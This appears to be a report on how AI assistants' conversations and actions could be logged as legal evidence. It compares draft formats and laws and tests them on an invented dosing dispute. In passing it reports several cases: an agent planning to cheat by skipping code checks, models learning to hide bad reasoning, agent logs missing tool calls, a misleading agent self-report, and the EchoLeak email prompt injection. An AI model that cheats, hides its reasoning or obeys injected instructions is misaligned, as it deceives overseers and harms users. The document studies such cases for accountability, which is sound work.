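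The disclosure duty covers evidence that the company has. If OpenAI had deleted the chat under its ordinary 30-day policy, before anyone could expect a lawsuit, the court would probably have no reason to apply the presumption. But the directive's introduction says that courts should also presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, this could help someone harmed by a high-risk system with no logs, but not most ChatGPT users, because no such requirement applies to ChatGPT.

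The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as Jake Moffatt's extra airfare. It also excludes information itself, such as the contents of an e-book. A provider could argue that dangerous advice is information rather than a defect in its software. Courts have not yet decided this question under the new rules.

### Two draft formats for an assistant's log

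Engineers have proposed formats that could specify details that the AI Act leaves open. Two are internet-drafts, which are proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log of an agent's actions that avoids storing private text. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a record of the conversation itself.

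| Item | Audit trail | Conversation record |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and answers | Optional hashes, never the text | Text, though the field is optional |
| Tool calls and results | Tool's name and hashes of the data | Tool's name and the full data |
| Model's reasoning | Optional hash | Text, if available, or an encrypted copy |
| Model's name | Optional | Required |
| Instructions and settings | Hash recommended at the start | No named field, but software can add one |
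| Time of each entry | Required | Optional |
| Refused actions | Marked "denied" | No specific field |
| Several answers to one question | No branches within a session | Can link each answer to the question |
| Hash chain | Required | None |
| Signature | Optional, one per entry | Optional, one for the whole record |

The first row matters most in a dispute over advice. If ChatGPT had used Sharif's format, the log of the bromide conversation would have shown when the assistant answered and perhaps a hash of the answer. The hash would have helped the man only if he had saved the exact text. A provider may store the text in a separate system linked to the log, but the format does not require this. A log in the other format would normally include the text of the answer, which would make it more useful as evidence and more damaging if it leaked.

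Short messages can be guessed from their hashes, although the audit-trail draft describes hashes as impossible to reverse. The input hash in the draft's own example begins with 9f86d081884c7d65, as does the SHA-256 hash of the word "test".

The audit trail has stronger rules for recording actions. For a high-risk system, software must write an entry before the agent changes anything outside itself, such as a database, and another afterwards. This would help preserve a record of failed attempts, like the rejected calls missing from SWE-agent's logs. For agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, Sharif also recommends that a separate program write the log, reasoning that such a program has no incentive to alter it. But the same company may run both the agent and the logging program, so the log would be more convincing if an outsider ran the logging program.

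When a company erases an entry from a hash-chained log, it leaves a marker containing the original entry's hash, so the next entry still has something to match. The marker also gives the date and reason for the deletion, but the chain doesn't protect these because the next entry contains only the original entry's hash. A company could change the reason from "internal cleanup" to "user's request", and the chain would still pass its check. A signature or timestamp on the marker itself would prevent this.

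Birkholz and colleagues rely on a signature instead of a chain. The software signs the record when the conversation ends or at set points during it, and they acknowledge that nobody can detect changes made before then. The signature doesn't cover an attached summary that includes the start time. Someone could change that time without invalidating the signature, so a reader should rely on the times inside the signed record. Because one signature covers the whole record, a user also can't remove a private message and still prove that the rest is genuine. Xing and colleagues' system for sealing conversations handles this better because it lets the user and provider sign an excerpt.

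### A draft is not a standard

Anyone can submit an internet-draft, which expires after six months unless its authors replace it. The current version of the audit-trail draft expires in February 2027. Birkholz and colleagues updated their draft in August 2026 without changing its data fields. In their slides for an IETF meeting, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, they noted that the IETF had no standard for such records. Another draft on the IETF's website would combine their format with one for conversations between people, which includes details of the participants and their consent.

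Neither draft is a safe guide to the law. Sharif wrote in August 2026 that the AI Act's logging duties took effect that month, although the Omnibus had already postponed them. Sharif also attributed the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Article 19. Birkholz and colleagues write that all the legal and industry frameworks they reviewed require protection against changes to logs, but their specific examples all come from frameworks other than the AI Act, such as payment-card security rules.

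The drafts also disagree about ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that could eventually matter more than either of them. Sharif cites it as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems. Birkholz and colleagues describe it as a standard on AI system logging that a joint ISO and IEC committee was still drafting in August 2026. Their description fits its title, *AI system logging*. Even after publication, following the standard would not automatically prove compliance with the AI Act, because only standards that the EU has formally recognized for that purpose carry that legal benefit.

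### Brokers already have to keep their messages

For decades, US securities brokers have kept their communications with customers. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep the messages they send and receive in the course of their business for at least three years, and to keep those messages easily accessible for the first two.

To prevent undetected tampering, the rule also lets a broker store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase. Since 2023, a broker can instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, so that someone can recreate the original. The system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. These requirements are much more specific than those in the AI Act.

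The rule applies whether a person or a machine wrote the message. If a customer asks a broker's chatbot about a fund's exit fee and the chatbot replies that there is none, the broker has received a question and sent an answer, and should keep both. If an employee uses ChatGPT to draft an email to a customer, the broker must keep the email it sends, but it is less clear whether the employee's exchange with ChatGPT counts as a business communication.

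Secure storage protects only the messages that reach it. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay the SEC $125 million after employees discussed business on WhatsApp and personal phones, outside the firm's record-keeping system. A brokerage that uses a chatbot could create a similar gap if it archived chats from its website but forgot those from its mobile app.

The rule is a useful model for retention, but it was written mainly for regulators. It lets the SEC inspect the records but doesn't give customers a right to copies. It also applies to a business whose customers expect it to record their trades, so it is weaker support for keeping someone's conversation with an AI assistant about a divorce for three years.

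### Companion chatbots

Some US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. New York also requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person.

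As enacted, neither law requires operators to keep the conversations. California's annual report must leave out personal information, so an operator could comply by keeping a running count of referrals. As evidence, that count would have the same limits as the one OpenAI cites in the Raine case.

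## What an assistant's log should contain, tested on a dispute

AI laws mostly let companies decide what their logs contain. But many of the disputes in earlier sections depended on missing information, so together they suggest what a useful log would contain.

### Who writes, holds and checks each record

| Record | Who writes it | Who holds it | What triggers it | Who may read it | Independent check |
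|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's crash recorder | The car's air bag module | The car's owner | A sharp change in speed or an air bag firing | The owner, and others with consent or a court order | Skid marks, damage, witnesses |
| Tesla's snapshot | The Autopilot computer | Tesla, and briefly the car | A crash | Tesla, and others through a lawsuit | The copy that experts recovered from the car |
| Horizon accounts | Fujitsu's software | Fujitsu | Every transaction | The Post Office on request; sub-postmasters saw recent reports | Bank records, for some transactions |
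| Cockpit recording | The aircraft's recorder | The airline, then investigators | None, as it runs continuously | Investigators; the public can read part of a transcript | The flight data recorder |
| Air Canada's chatbot | The airline's software, if it kept a log | The airline | Every message | The airline | Jake Moffatt's screenshot |
| ChatGPT conversation | OpenAI's software | OpenAI | Every message | The user and OpenAI, and others by court order | Screenshots or videos the user made |
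| Coding agents tested by Dai and colleagues | The harness | Whoever runs the harness | Every message and tool call | Whoever runs the harness | Ledgers of messages and of programs |

In most of these cases, the record came from a company that later had a stake in the dispute. People often found serious problems by comparing the record with something the company didn't control. Experts found Tesla's missing file by copying the car's memory chip, and a proxy revealed the tool calls that SWE-agent had left out of its logs. Sub-postmasters had almost nothing to compare with Horizon's figures.

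Unlike a crash recorder's data, an assistant's log contains private speech, may exist in several copies, and isn't triggered by a collision. Several copies can help, because each holder has different information. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imaginary financial firm whose assistant runs on another company's model. The assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction. The firm can read the conversations, the instructions and the stored documents, but can't inspect the model. The model's provider can check whether someone corrupted the training data. A regulator without help from either company can only observe and test the assistant from outside. If the firm and the provider labelled each conversation with the same identifier, an investigator could at least join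 their records.

Since there is no moment of impact, a provider could decide how long to keep a log based on what the assistant is doing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when someone needs to investigate. It would allow longer periods from the start for riskier uses, such as financial decisions or shopping with the user's accounts. Medical advice would clearly belong on that list too. Longer retention would not have covered Adam Raine's early chats unless the provider had recognized the risk in time.

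### Ten things to record

| What to record | Case that shows why |
|---|---|
| The answer exactly as the user saw or heard it | ChatGPT's copy button left out text that the website had displayed |
| The user's words and files, before any software changes them | Nobody can check whether the man with bromism said he would eat the bromide |
| Instructions from the provider and the deployer | Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm |
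| Documents and memories the assistant used | Microsoft's Copilot could use a file without logging its name |
| The exact model version and sampling settings | The bromism doctors could not tell whether the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0 |
| Tool calls and results, including refused calls | SWE-agent's logs lacked 37 calls that the model had made |
| Warnings and confirmation screens displayed | OpenAI used screenshots to prove that ChatGPT's page carried a warning |
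| Edited questions and regenerated answers | Frederick Riehl sent ChatGPT the same link three times and got three different answers |
| The time of each event, with its time zone | Tesla's server stored a 9:16 pm upload as 6:16 pm |
| Each occasion when staff read, changed or exported the record | Fujitsu's logs showed when some staff logged on but not what they changed |

For the first item, the app has to report what it displayed, including anything it cut off.

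Instructions matter because they can change an assistant's answers without leaving any sign in the conversation. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025, a change to the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A transcript would contain the strange answers but not the changed instructions that caused them.

A model's name is also too vague. The month before, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in a way that made it excessively flattering. The name stayed the same, so a log that recorded only "GPT-4o" would not show which version had praised a user's bad idea. *Agentic process evidence* defines separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered, but makes both optional.

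The log should keep a copy of the text the assistant used from any file or web page, because the source can change later. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains how a researcher got Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, to use a file without the audit log recording the file's name. Microsoft has since fixed this. In another Copilot flaw, EchoLeak, an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data. A log that kept the user's messages but not the email would show an innocent question and a leak, but not the instructions that caused it.

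The log should include confirmation screens because an agent may ask permission before it acts. Bindschaedler and colleagues record who approved an action, when, and the wording of the request. The wording matters because someone who pressed "OK" on a screen that didn't mention the price may not have agreed to pay it.

### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often hide some or all of this text from users. *Agentic process evidence* includes it in its proposed log, but Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out.

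An assistant's reasoning can reveal a mistake that isn't apparent from its answer. If an assistant misread a prescription for 0.5 mg as 5 mg, the misreading might appear only in the reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. Reasoning could also help an investigator find out whether a hidden instruction on a web page had diverted an agent.

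But the reasoning text is not always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that reasoning varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Readers may also trust it too much. In the harness experiment, the model readers overestimated how much of their evidence rested on anything beyond the agent's own words, and logging the reasoning would add more of those words.

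A less obvious drawback of logging a model's reasoning is that it could affect training. Ezell and colleagues describe research finding that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide bad behaviour. A company that expected courts to read its models' reasoning would have a motive to train them to write harmless-looking text, which would make the reasoning less useful to both courts and safety researchers.

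*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a partial check. Three independent programs record the agent's tool messages, commands and file changes, and a fourth scores how well the agent's account matches those records. This could expose an agent that reported a test it never ran, but not a false motive that fits the same actions, such as the Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked".

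The best compromise is probably to encrypt the reasoning, store it apart from the transcript and release it only in serious disputes. A court could then use it to decide where to look for other evidence, without treating it as a confession.

### Voice recordings

When someone speaks to an assistant, software usually turns the speech into text, and it may transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty". A log with only the text would show "fifty". The recording could show which number was spoken, and might also reveal that the user sounded confused or that someone else was speaking.

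However, a recording can identify the speaker and pick up relatives and visitors who never agreed to be recorded. It also takes more space than a transcript. A minute of speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second takes 120 kilobytes, while the 150 or so words spoken in that minute take about 900 bytes as text.

A provider could leave the recording on the user's phone and keep only its hash. In a dispute, the user could produce the recording and prove that nobody had changed it since the conversation. A user whose recording was unhelpful could delete it, but the provider would still have the text, and a court could ask why the recording was gone. For high-risk details such as doses, the assistant could display or repeat the number and ask the user to confirm it, which would prevent some of these disputes.

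### Whether anyone can recompute an answer

An examiner who reruns a model on ordinary servers to check a stored answer will often get a different one, even if the log contains the full input, the model version and the settings. In repeated runs by Thinking Machines, all 1,000 texts matched for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". That difference is trivial, but a similar split could determine whether an answer includes a warning.

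The team's fix made all the texts identical but slowed the model. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds, or 62% longer, on the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with a different program for running models. That program also accepts a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws, so an examiner could repeat an answer that involved chance.

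The seed and settings are still not enough to reproduce an answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of graphics processors can change it too. An examiner would also need the original model, matching software and hardware, and every word of the input. The provider may have retired the model by then. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that providers can also update models without announcing it, and that outsiders have no established way to confirm which version they are testing.

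Even an exact match would show only that the answer came from the logged question, not that the user had asked it. A dishonest provider could change "Can I eat it?" to "Can I clean with it?" in its log, run the model on the altered question and store the new answer. An examiner who recomputed that answer would get a perfect match. A mismatch on an ordinary server would show even less, because honest logs produce mismatches too.

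One replay mode in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system feeds the model's stored answers back to the agent's software, without running the model, to show how the software would react. None of the ten test replays called a live model. But only two of ten tasks that used tools ran to the end, because the system didn't also supply stored tool results.

A log therefore has to store the answer itself. The settings are worth adding because they take up little space and let an expert estimate how often the model gives such an answer.

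### What existing proposals would keep

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box can't interfere with the robot. The box can store what the user said, the robot's reply, clips from its microphones, and a reason for each decision, but all of these fields are optional. Typed commands and transcribed speech share one field, so a reader can't tell whether an odd command was the user's own wording or a transcription error.

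The box overwrites its oldest entries when it is full, as a cockpit voice recorder does. Each entry has a simple checksum that can catch accidental damage, but a forger could recompute it. The draft's example shows why entries need numbers as well as times. A "Run" command has the same timestamp as a "Halt" command eight entries earlier, although the entries just before and after it have timestamps more than ten seconds later. The order of the entries reveals this mistake, which is probably a copying error.

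*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) focuses on the organization behind an assistant. Its example is a bank customer who follows a chatbot's advice on a mortgage, then learns that the product is unsuitable. The proposed log would show which model and instructions were in use that day, who had approved them, and whether anyone had waived a safety requirement. But the prototype records each question and answer as a hash, with an optional short preview, so the bank would need another log to read what the chatbot told the customer.

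Microsoft keeps an audit log of Copilot's activity for business customers. It records the user, the time, the app, the model version, the files Copilot used, and whether the software detected an attempt to get round its safeguards. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft states that the audit log has only an identifier for the conversation, not its text. A separate tool tries to retrieve the text, but an administrator can set its retention period to zero days. In that case, an employer could prove that an employee used an agent at 10:02, but not what the agent told them.

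| Item | Winfield and colleagues | Ezell and colleagues | Ojewale and colleagues | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words exchanged | Optional | Yes | Hashes and an optional preview | Message identifiers |
| Instructions | No specific field | Yes | Version of the prompt template | No listed field |
| Documents used | No specific field | Yes | Settings for retrieving them | Names and locations |
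| Model version | Robot's version, optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actions | Movements and decisions, optional | Yes, including attempts and errors | Settings for the tools | Plugins, and files read or changed |
| Reasoning | Optional reason for a decision | Yes | No listed field | No listed field |

Ezell and colleagues' proposal comes closest to the ten items above, but it is meant for investigators who want to know why an agent failed. A user in a dispute also needs evidence of what appeared on the screen, which someone designing a log from the server's side can easily overlook.

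In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested a black box's log by staging an accident with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the witnesses and compared their accounts with the logged data. An invented dispute can test an assistant's log in a similar way.

### A carer says the assistant told her to double a dose

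Marta is a home carer whose client takes one heart tablet each morning. A pharmacy keeps his tablets in a locked dispenser in his home. Marta's assistant can ask the dispenser to release tablets, but she has to confirm the request on her phone.

On Monday he misses his heart tablet. At 8:02 on Tuesday, Marta asks the assistant what to do. The assistant searches his care plan and finds a line that says to give two vitamins the day after a missed one. It wrongly applies this to the heart tablets and tells her to give him two. She does, and he faints at 11:00. The provider denies that its assistant would give such advice.

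Suppose Marta has only a screenshot. It appears to show the advice, but she could have edited the page before taking it. It includes her question but not the care plan, so nobody can tell that the plan played a part in the advice. If the screenshot is genuine, the answer did reach her phone, but she might have opened it only after the ambulance left. Only her testimony connects the answer to the two tablets. A court would have little basis for dividing the blame between the provider and Marta.

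Suppose Marta saved nothing, but the provider has an ordinary log with all ten items. The log contains the advice, and that entry is convincing because the provider has no reason to invent evidence against itself. The log also contains the care plan, which explains the mistake. The app reported displaying the answer at 8:03, and Marta confirmed a request for two tablets at 8:04, which suggests that she saw the advice and followed it. A court could start to consider whether the provider should have prevented such a mix-up. But all this depends on the provider's honesty. If an employee had changed "two" to "one" throughout the log, Marta might have no way to prove it.

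A transcript that Marta's phone and the provider both signed at the time would remove that risk, and would protect the care plan too if the seal covered it. The phone's signature would show that the phone received the answer, but not that Marta read it, because the software signs automatically. The design by Xing and colleagues seals questions and answers, not requests to a dispenser, so the transcript alone would not show what she did next. A court could be confident that the assistant gave dangerous advice, but would still need evidence that the advice led to the double dose.

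The pharmacy, as a second writer, can supply that evidence from its own ledger. The dispenser received a request for two tablets at 8:04, Marta confirmed it 30 seconds later, and the drawer opened at 8:05. Together with the signed transcript, these records establish what the assistant said and in what context. The confirmation screen read "2 tablets (usual dose: 1)", so she probably saw the number even if she only skimmed the answer. Given the timing, she probably acted on the advice, though she may already have planned to double the dose. A blood test would be better evidence that her client swallowed both tablets.

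The ledger also complicates the question of fault. The pharmacy's dispenser released a double dose of a heart drug without raising an alarm, and Marta confirmed it despite the note about the usual dose. The provider could argue that both had a chance to catch its assistant's mistake.

### The same dispute with a false claim

In this version, the assistant tells Marta to give one tablet and call the pharmacist. It asks the dispenser for one tablet. At 8:09 Marta uses her own key to take out a second, and her client later faints. Afraid of losing her job, she edits the assistant's answer in her web browser to read "give two tablets" and takes a screenshot. Xing and colleagues list users framing the provider in this way among the threats that a sealed transcript should counter.

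| Question | Screenshot only | Provider's log only | Signed transcript | Signed transcript and pharmacy's ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant say it? | Apparently yes | No, if the log is honest | No | No |
| In what context? | Only what Marta shows | Her question and the care plan, if the log is honest | Her question, and the care plan if sealed | The same, plus a request for one tablet |
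| Did she see it? | Apparently yes | The log shows that the app displayed the correct advice | Her phone received the correct advice | The same, and she confirmed one tablet |
| Did she act because of it? | Only her word | No advice to double the dose appears in the log | There was no such advice to follow | No, as she took the second tablet with her own key |
| Who is at fault? | The provider seems to be | Depends on whether the court trusts the provider | Probably not the provider | Probably Marta |

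The provider's ordinary log is much weaker evidence in this case than it was when Marta was telling the truth. It was convincing then because it hurt the company that produced it, but now it helps the company, so Marta can argue that someone altered it. An ordinary log is therefore least persuasive when the provider is innocent, which gives a provider whose assistant gives good advice a strong reason to want a seal.

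A signed transcript still would not disprove every version of Marta's claim, because she might say that she had asked a different assistant or used another account. The court would also need the whole conversation, including regenerated answers, since one branch could contain the correct advice and another the dangerous advice. The pharmacy's ledger is useful against these new claims because it shows how she got the second tablet, whatever any assistant told her.

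She might also be wrong without lying. Suppose the full answer was "Give two tablets only if the pharmacist agrees", but her phone's lock screen showed only "Give two tablets", and she took out the second tablet without opening the app. The signed transcript would contain the full sentence, which would make her look dishonest. To show what happened, the record of what the user saw has to include the exact words displayed in notifications as well as in the chat window.
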